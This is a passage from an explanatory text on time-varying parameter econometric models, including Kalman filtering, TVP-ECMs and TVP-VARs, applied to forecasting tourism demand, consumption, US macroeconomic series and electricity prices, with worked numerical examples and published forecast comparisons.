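| 0.07 | 88% | 57% |
| 0.17 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.33 | 30% | 13% |
| 0.67 | 7% | 2% |

With a ratio of 0.17, the coefficient's typical drift over 30 years would be almost as large as the typical year's noise (0.17 × √30 = 0.9). Yet maximum likelihood would estimate zero drift in one-third to two-thirds of samples, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that an elasticity has stayed constant.

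Stock and Watson's example is the trend growth of US output per head from 1947 to 1995. The first version of maximum likelihood gave a variance of zero, so estimated trend growth was a constant 1.8% a year. Their alternative tests whether the coefficient is stable, then selects the amount of drift for which the test statistic would exceed its observed value half of the time. Six such tests gave estimates of the quarterly standard deviation of trend growth between zero and 0.13 percentage points. The highest implies that trend growth fell from 2.25% a year in the 1950s to 1.36% in the early 1990s. The 90% confidence interval for that estimate runs from zero to 0.62, so the amount of drift remained very uncertain even with 49 years of quarterly data. The method is also less efficient than maximum likelihood when the drift is large. Its theory excludes explanatory variables that are random walks,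 which rules out an equation in the levels of income and prices.

The opposite mistake is to set w too high, so that the coefficients follow the noise. In a simulation in *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2022), raising the variances of two coefficients from one millionth to one thousandth widened the range of plausible values so much that it was no longer possible to tell whether those coefficients changed.

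*Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions* (2020) offers another way to see the choice. Estimating a random-walk coefficient from the full sample is the same as choosing the path of β that minimises

Σ(dₜ − βₜgₜ)² + (h/w) × Σ(βₜ − βₜ₋₁)²

The first sum penalises a poor fit and the second penalises movement in the coefficient. In the worked example h/w is 5. A larger ratio gives a smoother path, which approaches a horizontal line as the ratio grows. The researcher can choose the ratio by cross-validation, leaving out some observations in turn and keeping the ratio that gives the best predictions of them.

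Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2016), in *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework*, use a prior that pulls each coefficient's noise variance towards zero. It works much like the Minnesota prior for VARs, but it pulls a changing coefficient towards a fixed one, so the coefficient keeps changing only if the data support this strongly enough.

### Forecasting with the latest coefficients

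The expected change in a random walk is zero, so the best forecast of a coefficient's value in any future year is its latest estimate. After the update in the worked example, the forecaster uses an elasticity of 1.8 for every future year. The uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon, because the variance of the elasticity rises by 0.01 a year, from 0.025 now to 0.065 in four years.

The forecaster predicts demand by multiplying the latest coefficients by forecasts of income and prices. In *New Forecasting Models*, Li and Song suggest taking those forecasts from a statistics office or a separate time series model.

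Holding the coefficient at its latest value makes the forecasts lag behind a steady trend. Suppose the income elasticity in the earlier example falls from 2.4 to 1.4 over 25 years, or by 0.04 a year. With the settled gain of 0.36, the filter's estimate stays about 0.04/0.36 = 0.11 too high, compared with 0.5 for the fixed-coefficient regression at the end of the sample. A forecaster could remove the lag by adding a trend to the state equation, but would then have to estimate the trend too, and extending it for another 25 years would take the elasticity down to 0.4.

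### Rolling-window regressions

A simpler way to track changing coefficients is to run an ordinary regression on a window of recent years, perhaps the last ten, and move the window forward each year. This gives every year in the window equal weight and earlier years none, whereas the Kalman filter gives older years gradually less weight.

We can calculate how much this difference matters in the one-coefficient example. Suppose there are 30 years of data, income grows by 1% every year and h is 0.05. In the first column the elasticity drifts with a variance of 0.01 a year, and in the second it is constant. The filter assumes a variance of 0.01 in both. The figures are mean squared errors for forecasts of demand growth one year ahead, including the 0.05 from noise that no method can predict.

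| Method | Elasticity drifts | Elasticity is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all 30 years | 0.157 | 0.052 |
| 10-year window | 0.094 | 0.055 |
| 4-year window | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Kalman filter | 0.078 | 0.061 |

When the elasticity drifts, the filter's error is half that of the full-sample regression. When the elasticity is constant, the filter's error is 18% larger because it follows noise. A four-year moving window, the best length for this amount of drift, does almost as well as the filter. Belsley (1973), in *The Applicability of the Kalman Filter in the Determination of Systematic Parameter Variation*, concluded that the filter has essentially the same drawbacks as a moving window. Both methods require the analyst to decide how quickly to discount past data.

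The filter has a clearer advantage when the equation has several coefficients. A regression with four coefficients fits any four years of data perfectly, leaving no residuals from which to estimate the noise, so the window must be longer than the drift alone would require. The filter has no such minimum because it starts from last year's estimates. It can also let the price elasticity drift quickly and the income elasticity slowly, while a window estimates every coefficient from the same years of data.

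### Filtered and smoothed estimates

The elasticity of 1.8 in the worked example is a filtered estimate, because it uses data only up to that year. A smoothed estimate uses the whole sample, including later years. Suppose that in the following year income again grows by 1% but demand grows by 2.14%. The forecast error is 0.34, and with a gain of 0.41 the elasticity rises to 1.94. This also suggests that the first year's estimate was too low. The Kalman smoother revises it by a share of the new change, equal to the first year's variance after its update divided by the next year's predicted variance:

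1.80 + (0.025/0.035) × (1.94 − 1.80) = 1.90

The smoothed value is the better estimate of the first year's elasticity, but a forecaster working in that year had only the estimate of 1.80. A forecasting test that used smoothed coefficients would therefore include information from the period being forecast.

In the last year of the sample the two estimates are the same, since there are no later data. Forecasts always start from this estimate, but it is the least reliable because it has observations on only one side. *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020), which compares random-walk coefficients with a machine learning alternative, found clear cases in US data where later observations substantially changed the estimated recent path of a random-walk coefficient.

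Filtered estimates can change from year to year even when the true coefficient is constant. In *Time Varying Parameter model*, a discussion on Estima's user forum, TomDoan explains that they move even when the coefficient noise is set to zero, because each year adds information about a fixed number. The smoothed estimates from such a model are the same in every year. In the worked example, the estimate would still have moved from 2.0 to 1.82 with w set to zero. This kind of movement has to be ruled out before a change in the filtered estimates can be interpreted as a change in preferences.

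### The long-run TVP model and the TVP-ECM

Tourism researchers, who took up TVP models in the late 1990s, mainly use two forms. The long-run TVP model is the static regression with changing elasticities:

ln Qₜ = β₀ + β₁ₜ ln Yₜ + β₂ₜ ln Pₜ + β₃ₜ ln Sₜ + β₄Dₜ + εₜ

The time-varying parameter model does not require a stable long-run relationship between demand and its causes, and it has no mechanism for returning demand to its long-run level. Part of a forecast error still affects later forecasts. If spending is higher than forecast this year, the filter adjusts the coefficients to fit it better, and next year's forecast starts from those new values.

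The coefficient on the dummy stays fixed because a one-off event gives no information about how its effect might change over time. The dummy also keeps the filter from attributing the fall in spending during the oil crisis to a change in travellers' income and price elasticities.

The choice of units can affect this model. If the forecaster sets the income index to 1 in a base year, its logarithm is zero in that year, and changing the elasticity doesn't change predicted demand for that year. If the index is 100, its logarithm is 4.6, and raising the elasticity by 0.1 raises predicted demand by 58%. A regression with fixed coefficients absorbs the change of base in its intercept. A model whose elasticity drifts independently of the intercept can't, so its forecasts may depend on the base chosen.

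The TVP-ECM avoids this because it uses changes in the logarithms, which don't depend on the base year. Li and colleagues took the gap from the static regression, as in the Engle–Granger method, and then used the Kalman filter to estimate

Δln Qₜ = β₁ₜΔln Yₜ + β₂ₜΔln Pₜ + β₃ₜΔln Sₜ + β₄ΔDₜ − λₜgapₜ₋₁ + vₜ

so that the short-run elasticities and the speed of adjustment, λₜ, can all change. The long-run elasticities can't, because they come from the static regression. The table compares the final estimates for France, at the end of 2004, with those from the two corresponding models with fixed coefficients.

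| | Static regression | Long-run TVP model | Engle–Granger ECM | TVP-ECM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.20 | 2.82 | 2.13 | 1.32 |
| Own price | −2.26 | −1.16 | −0.75 | −0.59 |
| Price of substitutes | 0.85 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Oil crisis dummy | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Gap closed per year | – | – | 48% | 53% |

These differences have large effects on forecasts. With the changes in income and prices from the first French example, for which the static regression gave growth of 2.9%, the long-run TVP model gives 7.3%. In the ECM example, where spending started 10% above its long-run level and income grew by 2%, the fixed ECM gave a fall of 0.6%, and the TVP-ECM gives a fall of 2.6%:

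1.321 × 2 − 0.529 × 10 = −2.6

The income elasticity is higher than its fixed counterpart in one TVP model and lower in the other. The two results can differ in this way because one model measures the response of the level of spending and the other measures the response within a year. The estimated effect of the oil crisis shrinks from a fall of 21% in the static regression to 8% in the long-run TVP model. The changing elasticities have probably absorbed some of this effect, especially as the crisis came in the third year of the data, when the coefficients were still very uncertain.

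Some of the other final estimates are too imprecise to rely on. The TVP-ECM's income elasticity is 0.53 for Greece (standard error 1.63) and 1.75 for Portugal (standard error 2.91). These standard errors are probably too small, because the filter's formula treats the noise variances as known. The speeds of adjustment are more precise and range from 43% a year for Greece to 78% for Italy.

Li and colleagues argue that a constant speed of adjustment is too strict an assumption in a changing economy. Letting the speed vary can also reduce forecast errors when the long-run level has moved. In the second year of the earlier airline route example, spending was 6.8 points above the outdated long-run level, and the ECM's growth forecast was 6.8 points too low. If only λ can change, its variance is 0.02 and h is 9, the filter lowers λ from 0.48 to 0.39. The next forecast is more accurate because it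 gives less weight to the gap from the outdated level, although travellers have not become slower to adjust.

### The seasonal version

Quarterly demand has a seasonal pattern that can itself change, for example when cheap winter flights draw visitors away from the summer. Song and colleagues, in their 2008 study of 25 destinations, included this in the state equations:

β₀ₜ = β₀,ₜ₋₄ + ω₀ₜ for the intercept
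βⱼₜ = βⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + ωⱼₜ for the other coefficients

The intercept for this summer starts from last summer's value, while the elasticities start from their spring values. In effect, the model has four intercepts and updates each of them once a year. To put the model in state space form, the researcher includes the latest four intercepts among the unobserved coefficients.

Suppose that, in a model of log demand, the summer intercept is 4.80 and the autumn intercept is 4.20. If log demand this summer is 0.10 above forecast and the gain for the intercept is 0.4, the summer intercept rises to 4.84, and next summer's forecast will be about 4% higher. The autumn forecast still starts from 4.20, which is appropriate if only summers have become busier. If a new airline route has raised demand all year round, the model adjusts largely one season at a time, although some of the increase reaches the other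 seasons' forecasts sooner through the revised elasticities. Ordinary seasonal dummies, by contrast, keep the same seasonal pattern for the whole sample.

A later model separates these two kinds of change. *Forecasting tourist arrivals using time-varying parameter structural time series models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2011) combines changing elasticities with a structural time series model, which has separate components for the trend and the seasonal pattern. A year-round rise can then enter the trend without changing the seasonal pattern.

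### Early tests on UK consumption and house prices

Before TVP models became common in tourism, Haiyan Song and several co-authors tested them on British data. Arns and Bhattacharya (2005), in *Modelling Aggregate Consumption Growth with Time-Varying Parameters*, report that the standard error correction models of UK consumption, which had fixed coefficients, forecast badly in the late 1980s. The usual explanations are financial liberalisation, which made borrowing easier, and a change in people's expectations around 1987–88.

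*Forecasting aggregate consumers’ expenditure in the U.K* (1995) tested the 1978 consumption equation of Davidson, Hendry, Srba and Yeo on four combinations of consumption measure and data type, and the equation predicted poorly in all of them. With seasonally adjusted data, a version with varying coefficients did better and did not tend to underpredict the growth of total spending. *A time-varying parameter consumption model for the UK* (1995) found the time-varying parameter approach particularly useful for forecasting spending on non-durable goods and services when the model's structure was unstable.

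Song, Romilly and Liu (1998), in *The UK consumption function and structural instability*, built a TVP model of non-durable consumption from Friedman's permanent income hypothesis, using data for 1964 to 1990. It forecast better than two widely used models with constant coefficients, and still did after they gave those models changing coefficients too. At least part of its advantage must therefore have come from the choice of variables and the form of the equation rather than from changing coefficients. Song, Liu and Romilly (1996) had earlier found that a TVP consumption model for China also generally forecast better than the alternatives.

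House prices were another natural candidate for a model with changing coefficients, because deregulation and competition among lenders had removed many limits on mortgages in the 1980s. *Forecasting UK house prices* (Brown, Song and MacGillivray, 1997) used data for 1968 to 1992 and found that a regression with changing coefficients forecast better than an error correction model, a VAR and an autoregression.

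These cases favoured the method because the researchers chose markets where they already knew or suspected that relationships had shifted. Stock and Watson's *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* reported a much broader experiment, covering 76 monthly US series and all 5,700 forecasting relationships between pairs of them. The tests found widespread instability, but TVP models and other adaptive methods had only limited success in using it to improve on fixed-coefficient forecasts. A stability test can detect that a coefficient moved in the past, but a forecast improves only if the latest estimate is close enough to next year's coefficient to make up for the extra noise from relying on fewer observations.

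## Do forecasts improve when every equation in a system may change?

A time-varying parameter VAR (TVP-VAR) is a vector autoregression in which every coefficient may drift over time. For the earlier example of domestic holiday spending and income, the equations become

dₜ = a₁ₜ + b₁ₜdₜ₋₁ + c₁ₜgₜ₋₁ + e₁ₜ
gₜ = a₂ₜ + b₂ₜdₜ₋₁ + c₂ₜgₜ₋₁ + e₂ₜ

and each of the six coefficients follows its own random walk. As with a single equation, the forecaster uses the latest estimates for all future periods.

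In that example, when the effect of income growth on demand fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the fixed VAR forecast demand growth of 3.2% and 3.0% instead of the true 2.6% and 2.2%. A TVP-VAR that had lowered its estimate to 0.4 by then would have forecast 2.8% and 2.5%.

### When the size of the shocks changes

Most TVP-VARs also let the typical size of the shocks change, which economists call stochastic volatility. The logarithm of each shock's variance follows a random walk:

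ln hₜ = ln hₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

Working with the logarithm keeps the variance positive. In *Large Hybrid Time-Varying Parameter VARs*, Chan (2019) traces the standard versions of the model to Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent and to Giorgio Primiceri. Cogley and Sargent's 2005 model lets the coefficients and volatility change but keeps the links between shocks in the same period fixed. Primiceri's model of the same year lets these links change too, so an unexpected rise of one percentage point in demand growth might come with 0.2 points of extra income growth in one decade and 0.5 points in another.

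Changing volatility mainly affects forecast intervals. Suppose the forecast is 3.2% growth and the shocks have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from −0.7% to 7.1%. If the standard deviation doubles, the interval runs from −4.6% to 11.0%, but the central forecast is still 3.2%.

Volatility also affects the central forecast, because it determines how far the coefficients move after an error. In the earlier Kalman filter example, a forecast error of −0.4 lowered the income elasticity from 2.0 to 1.8. If the noise variance had been 0.20 that year instead of 0.05, the gain would have been 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the elasticity would have fallen only to 1.92. A forecaster who assumes constant volatility will mistake part of a turbulent year's noise for a change in behaviour. Christopher Sims raised this objection to an early TVP-VAR by Cogley and Sargent,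 as Renzetti (2024) recounts in *Theory coherent shrinkage of Time-Varying Parameters in VARs*.

### Counting the unknowns

An ordinary VAR with m variables and p lags has m + pm² coefficients. Primiceri's model adds m(m − 1)/2 links between shocks and m shock variances, and the coefficients, links and variances all change every period. The table assumes two lags.

| Variables | Coefficients | Links | Shock variances | Unknowns per period | Unknowns per data point |
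|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 46 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 820 | 190 | 20 | 1,030 | 51.5 |

A longer sample doesn't improve the ratio in the last column, because each new period adds a new set of unknowns. The estimates again depend on the random walks, which keep each value close to the previous one.

Chan limits the unknowns by using the data to determine which equations need to change. In each equation, one on-off switch controls whether the coefficients change over time, and another controls whether the links to other variables in the same period do. Volatility changes in every equation. With 20 variables there are 39 switches, since the first equation has no such links, and about 550 billion possible combinations. The forecast is an average over these combinations, with more weight on those that predict the data better one period ahead.

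To test the method, Chan simulated 300 datasets with 12 variables and 200 observations each. The method detected changing coefficients in 89% to 94% of cases and wrongly found change in fixed ones in 1% to 6%. It was less reliable for the links, wrongly finding change in them in 29% to 40% of cases where only the equation's coefficients changed.

Chan then applied the method to 20 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2018. The estimated probability that the coefficients change over time was above 95% in the equations for output, industrial production and two measures of the money supply. It was 72% for one measure of consumer price inflation and 47% for producer prices. For the other 14 equations, including consumer spending, it was 2% or less. These probabilities depend partly on how the equations are set up. The probability was zero for a second measure of consumer price inflation, perhaps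 because its equation already includes the current value of the first.

### Forecasts of the US economy

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change*, an influential early test of the TVP-VAR, D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2009) forecast US inflation, unemployment and the interest rate in real time, allowing both coefficients and volatility to change. They report that the model forecast all three variables accurately. For inflation, its mean squared error was lower than those of fixed-coefficient VARs, a naive forecast and autoregressions with changing coefficients. Its advantage over the autoregressions suggests that modelling the links among the variables improved the forecasts, as well as allowing for change over time.

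Renzetti's results are less favourable. They come from a model of output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate (the US central bank's main interest rate), with forecasts for 1985 to 2019. The table shows root mean squared errors for forecasts one quarter and one year ahead.

| Model | Output, quarter | Output, year | Inflation, quarter | Inflation, year | Interest rate, quarter | Interest rate, year |
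|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-coefficient Bayesian VAR | 0.342 | 0.404 | 0.285 | 0.410 | 0.040 | 0.414 |
| Standard TVP-VAR | 0.428 | 0.647 | 0.336 | 0.286 | 0.045 | 0.567 |
| TVP-VAR with changing volatility | 0.499 | 0.531 | 0.300 | 0.276 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Theory-coherent TVP-VAR | 0.303 | 0.362 | 0.272 | 0.276 | 0.061 | 0.516 |

The standard TVP-VAR's error for output growth was 25% larger than the fixed model's one quarter ahead and 60% larger one year ahead. Renzetti suggests that the model with changing coefficients was fitting noise. Changing coefficients improved inflation forecasts only at the longer horizons, reducing the error by 30% one year ahead. The fixed model was more accurate one quarter ahead.

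The theory-coherent version pulls the changing coefficients towards values implied by a small New Keynesian model, in which spending depends on interest rates, inflation depends on spending and expected inflation, and the central bank responds to both. The method works as if the researcher had added artificial observations from the theory, the number of which is estimated from the data, to the real observations. Compared with the standard TVP-VAR, this version reduced the forecast error for output growth by 29% one quarter ahead and 44% one year ahead, but it made the interest rate forecast worse one quarter ahead.

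Renzetti also simulated an economy whose response to a shock changed for 28 of 139 quarters. A standard TVP-VAR estimated the responses too imprecisely to reveal the change, so the model may miss real changes in samples of this length.

### Changing coefficients or changing volatility?

Renzetti's tests give some indication of what changing volatility contributes on its own. Letting volatility change over time in a standard TVP-VAR improved the central forecasts in seven of nine cases (three variables at three horizons). It also improved the density forecasts, which give a probability to every possible outcome and so provide the forecast intervals, in all nine cases.

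Chan compared the hybrid model with three alternatives on all 20 US variables, using forecasts for 1985 to 2018. The table shows the median gain over each alternative. For central forecasts, the gain is the percentage reduction in root mean squared error. For density forecasts, it is 100 times the increase in the average log density at the actual outcome, so a gain of 14 means the typical density there was about 15% higher.

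| Hybrid model compared with | Central, 1 quarter | Central, 4 quarters | Density, 1 quarter | Density, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficients, constant volatility | 5.1 | 6.0 | 14 | 13 |
| Fixed coefficients, changing volatility | 1.7 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| All coefficients and volatility changing | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

When the fixed-coefficient model also has changing volatility, the hybrid's gain in density forecasts one quarter ahead drops from 14 to 0.8, so nearly all of that gain came from volatility. For central forecasts, changing coefficients and links seem to account for about a third of the gain one quarter ahead and two-thirds four quarters ahead. These shares are approximate because medians do not add up exactly.

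Chan also compared the model in which everything changes with the one that has fixed coefficients and changing volatility. Letting every coefficient change made the central forecasts slightly better for most variables but the density forecasts worse for many. In a system with only output, inflation and unemployment, the fixed-coefficient model also fitted the data better.

A better forecast is weak evidence that behaviour has changed. For consumer spending, the hybrid model's error one quarter ahead was more than 10% lower than a conventional VAR's, but the estimated probability that the coefficients in the spending equation had changed was only 1%. Most of the improvement probably came from allowing for changes in volatility or in the links between variables, or from better forecasts of the other variables.

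### How certain are the gains?

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, measured the uncertainty in a TVP-VAR's advantage. They forecast quarterly US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate one to eight quarters ahead, from 1991 to 2019. Their TVP-VAR follows Primiceri, with two lags and changing coefficients and volatility. The benchmark is the same model with constant coefficients and volatility.

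They measure the improvement with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (average score of the TVP-VAR / average score of the benchmark)

The score for central forecasts is the sum of squared errors over the three variables and eight horizons, so variables and horizons with large errors count most.

On this measure the TVP-VAR was 1.8% better, with a 90% confidence band from 14.4% worse to 18% better. Its root mean squared error was an estimated 0.9% lower, with a band from 7% higher to 9% lower. The data are therefore consistent with a useful gain, no gain or a considerable loss.

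To calculate the band, Pohle and colleagues repeatedly drew blocks of nine consecutive quarters from the record of forecast scores, joined them into artificial records as long as the original and recalculated the skill. Drawing whole blocks preserves the tendency of bad quarters to follow one another. If the width of the band shrinks with the square root of the number of quarters, distinguishing a 1.8% gain from zero would take more than 2,000 years of data.

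The results are clearer for density forecasts and short horizons.

| Forecast | Estimated improvement | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| Central, all variables and horizons | 1.8% | −14.4% to 18% |
| Density, all variables and horizons | 6.2% | −2.3% to 14.7% |
| Central, all variables, 1 quarter | 13.4% | 0.3% to 26.5% |
| Density, all variables, 1 quarter | about 15% | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| Central, output growth, 1 quarter | 5.4% | −12% to 22.7% |
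| Central, federal funds rate, 1 quarter | 32.2% | 11.1% to 53.2% |

The bands for single horizons are wider than ordinary confidence intervals because they allow for the number of comparisons. With eight independent intervals at the 90% level, the chance that all eight contain the true values is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For eight horizons, Pohle and colleagues therefore extend each band 2.5 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.64. After this correction, the gain for all variables together is still statistically significant up to two quarters ahead for central forecasts and three for density forecasts.

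Much of the short-run gain seems to come from the interest rate, the variable that Renzetti's TVP-VARs forecast worse than a fixed Bayesian VAR did. The two tests differ in their periods, priors and treatment of volatility, so it is unclear why their results disagree. Output growth is probably the closest comparison to demand, and the gain in forecasting it could easily be zero.

The benchmark has neither changing coefficients nor changing volatility, so even a clear gain over it would not show which of the two helped. Pohle and colleagues re-estimated both models each quarter on the latest 120 quarters, so the benchmark's estimates could also shift as old data dropped out. They warn that their bands tend to be too narrow when forecast errors persist over time, so the true uncertainty may be even larger.

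### Error correction systems for electricity prices

A cointegrated VAR can have changing coefficients as well. With one lagged change it is

Δzₜ = cₜ + αₜβ′zₜ₋₁ + ΓₜΔzₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where β′zₜ₋₁ is again the gap from the long-run relationships. Suppose the price of electricity at 9 a.m. is €10 above its normal relationship with the 8 a.m. price. If αₜ for the 9 a.m. price is −0.6, this gap lowers the next day's price by €6. If αₜ later changes to −0.3, the same gap lowers it by only €3.

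Hauzenberger, Pfarrhofer and Rossini (2020), in *Sparse time-varying parameter VECMs with an application to modeling electricity prices*, let αₜ, Γₜ and the size of the shocks change, but keep β fixed. If β also changed, it would be hard to separate from αₜ, because the data determine only their product. To limit the number of coefficients, they use a prior that shrinks them towards zero, then set the smallest to exactly zero. This last step, which they call sparsification, also lets the number of long-run relationships change from day to day.

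They forecast German prices one day ahead, for 11 daytime hours and a night-time average, from July 2018 to December 2019. Each forecast used the previous 400 days. Every model has changing volatility, so comparing versions with fixed and changing coefficients isolates the effect of the coefficients. The table gives whole-day errors for the versions with normally distributed shocks, relative to a fixed autoregression in price changes. Lower figures are better.

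| Model | Central, fixed | Central, changing | Density, fixed | Density, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction, four long-run relationships | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Error correction, two long-run relationships | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Error correction, sparsified | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| VAR in levels | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Single-price autoregression in levels | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

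The density figures for the whole day are much lower than those for any single hour, so they are safer for comparing these models with one another than for measuring the gain over the benchmark.

Letting coefficients change over time did not improve the systems' central forecasts. It did help the autoregressions, which forecast each hour's price only from its own past. This may be because changing coefficients partly make up for missing information about other hours, which a system already includes. Letting coefficients change also improved some density forecasts, most clearly for the VAR in levels. But Hauzenberger and colleagues often found the differences among the multivariate models negligible, and a formal test could not rule out most of them as the best for the day as a whole.

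### The probability of a tourism boom

A tourism ministry may want to know how likely tourism is to speed up while the rest of the economy slows. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Scenario Forecasting for Global Tourism*, forecast such probabilities for 25 countries using quarterly data from 1993 to 2016. They define four scenarios by whether growth in GDP and growth in tourism exports (foreign visitors' spending) are each above or below its own average over the previous four quarters.

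Wu and colleagues use a panel VAR, in which each country's variables depend on past values from all the countries. With 25 countries, four variables per country and one lag, the model has 100² = 10,000 coefficients, not counting intercepts. They build each coefficient from a common part, a part for the country and a part for the variable. That leaves 1 + 25 + 4 = 30 values to estimate, which may drift over time.

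A "forgetting factor" of 0.9 controls the drift. Before each update, the model divides the variance of these values by 0.9, which raises it by 11% and gradually reduces the weight of older data. A similar rule updates the size of the shocks:

new variance = 0.9 × old variance + 0.1 × (latest forecast error)²

If the variance is 4 and growth differs from the forecast by six percentage points, the new variance is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 = 7.2, so the standard deviation rises from 2.0 to 2.7.

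The size of the shocks affects the forecast probabilities even if the central forecast stays the same. Suppose tourism growth is forecast to be one percentage point above its recent average. The probability that growth speeds up is 84% if the shocks have a standard deviation of one point, 69% if it is two and 60% if it is four. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of each scenario by simulating the model 500 times and counting how often the scenario occurred.

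They judged the forecasts mainly by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the four probabilities and what happened. If the forecast gives probabilities of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and the first scenario occurs, the score is

0.45² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.275

A forecaster who gives every scenario a 25% chance always scores 0.75, and lower scores are better.

The version with fixed coefficients and changing shock sizes had the best average Brier score at every horizon from one to six quarters. Letting the coefficients change too was best only at seven and eight quarters. This agrees with Chan's finding that volatility accounts for most of the short-run gain in density forecasts. But results varied by country, and even at one quarter, the version with fixed coefficients was best in only 11 of the 25 countries. When Wu and colleagues instead counted how often the scenario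 forecast as most likely occurred, an ordinary VAR with two lags came first at five and seven quarters.

These scores measure only how well the model predicts whether growth will speed up or slow down. Wu and colleagues left for later research the question of whether letting both the coefficients and the size of the shocks change also improves ordinary forecasts of tourism demand.

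## Do changing coefficients show that consumer preferences have changed?

A demand coefficient can change because people's tastes have changed, because they have become richer, because different people are buying, or because the model leaves out something that affects demand. In Li and colleagues' TVP-ECM of UK tourist spending in France, for example, the short-run income elasticity declines, especially from the mid-1980s, and ends at 1.32 in 2004. They conclude that as incomes rose, UK residents came to see travel to France as less of a luxury. Spending also became less sensitive to French prices, which they link to the falling popularity of mass tourism in Western Europe.

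The final estimates are too imprecise to show whether preferences changed. The income elasticity has a standard error of 0.40, so its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 2.12, just short of the fixed-coefficient estimate of 2.13. The final price elasticity is −0.59 with a standard error of 0.32, which puts it half a standard error from the fixed estimate of −0.75. Li and colleagues also describe the coefficient on the price of substitutes as rising from negative to positive, a sign of growing competition between France and Spain, but its final value is still −0.37.

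Whether a good is a luxury depends on how much people's purchases respond to income after they have fully adjusted. The TVP-ECM's income elasticity covers only the first year, so it could fall simply because people take longer to react. The long-run TVP model's final income elasticity is higher than the static estimate, so it does not support the idea that France had become less of a luxury.

### How fixed preferences can produce a falling elasticity

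Even a genuine fall in both elasticities would not require a change in tastes. Economists call preferences homothetic if a person whose income doubles, at unchanged prices, buys twice as much of everything. All income elasticities are then equal to one. With non-homothetic preferences, spending patterns change as people get richer. Suppose a household's utility is

u = 0.1 ln(q + 1,111) + 0.9 ln z

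where q is travel and z is everything else. If travel costs p per unit and other goods cost £1, the household does best by choosing

q = 0.1Y/p − 1,000

With p equal to one, it doesn't travel until its income Y reaches £10,000, and then spends 10p of each extra pound on travel.

| Income | Spending on travel | Income elasticity | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £1,000 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
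| £30,000 | £2,000 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| £40,000 | £3,000 | 1.33 | −1.33 |

The utility function is the same in every row, but the household becomes less sensitive to both income and price, as UK travellers to France apparently did. A log-linear model has the wrong functional form for this household. If its coefficients can change, they will shrink towards zero, which looks like a change in tastes.

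An income elasticity of 2.2 could not stay constant forever, because the share of income spent on the good would grow by a factor of 2.3 each time income doubled. A share of 2% would pass 100% after five doublings.

A researcher can test whether changes in income explain the changing coefficients by letting the elasticity depend on income and keeping the other coefficients fixed. If that model fits as well as one with drifting coefficients, there is no need to assume a change in tastes. With 33 years of data the test is weak, because income mostly rises over time and its effect is hard to separate from that of a gradual change in tastes.

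### Omitted causes, changing travellers and bad data

*Time Varying Parameter and Fixed Parameter Linear AIDS*, by Li, Song and Witt, lists possible reasons for changing coefficients, including errors in the model's specification, nonlinear relationships, proxy variables and combining data on different consumers. Several of these could apply to France.

The French equation leaves out air fares. Suppose spending grows by 2% for each 1% rise in income and by 0.5% for each 1% fall in fares. While income grows by 2% a year and fares fall by 4%, spending grows by 6%, and a model without fares gives an income elasticity of 3. When fares stop falling, spending grows by 4% and the estimated elasticity drops to 2. Leaving out a marketing campaign that expanded along with incomes and then levelled off would have the same effect. If fares fell faster in later years, however, the omission would hide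 part of a true decline in the income elasticity.

The mix of travellers may also have changed. France receives a larger proportion of business travellers from the UK than the other four destinations. If holiday spending has an income elasticity of 2 and business spending one of 0.5, the overall elasticity is 1.7 when business accounts for 20% of spending and 1.4 when it accounts for 40%. But rising incomes alone would shift the mix towards holidays, since holiday spending grows faster. This explanation therefore works only if business travel grew for another reason, such as closer trade links.

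A shortage of hotel rooms can also lower the estimate. If higher incomes would raise spending by 4%, but hotels have room for only 2% more guests and don't raise their prices, the measured response is halved. The shortage won't show up in the relative price index, because prices haven't changed.

Errors in measuring income have a less obvious effect. In an ordinary regression with an intercept, random errors in income growth multiply the estimated elasticity by

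variance of true growth / (variance of true growth + variance of the error)

Suppose the true elasticity is 2 and the measurement error in growth has a variance of 1. If the variance of true growth is 4, the estimated elasticity is 1.6. If the economy becomes steadier and the variance of true growth falls to 1, the estimate falls to 1.0, even though travellers' preferences and the accuracy of the statistics have not changed.

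Finally, some of the movement, especially in the early years, may occur because the filter updates its estimate as observations are added, even if the true coefficient is constant. Smoothed estimates, which use the full sample for every period, would show how much of the decline remains without this effect.

### The almost ideal demand system

One way to tie coefficients more closely to preferences is to start from a theory of consumer choice. The almost ideal demand system (AIDS), which de Mello compared with her VARs, does this. Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer introduced it in 1980. It starts from the lowest cost, c, of reaching a given standard of living, u, at given prices. If Spain takes 30% of a travel budget, a 1% rise in Spanish prices raises the cost of the same holidays by about 0.3%. A good's budget share is therefore the percentage change in cost that goes with a 1% rise in its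 price. Deaton and Muellbauer chose a cost function of the form

ln c = a(p) + u × b(p)

where a and b depend only on prices. Working out the effect of each price on cost, and then replacing u with spending, gives

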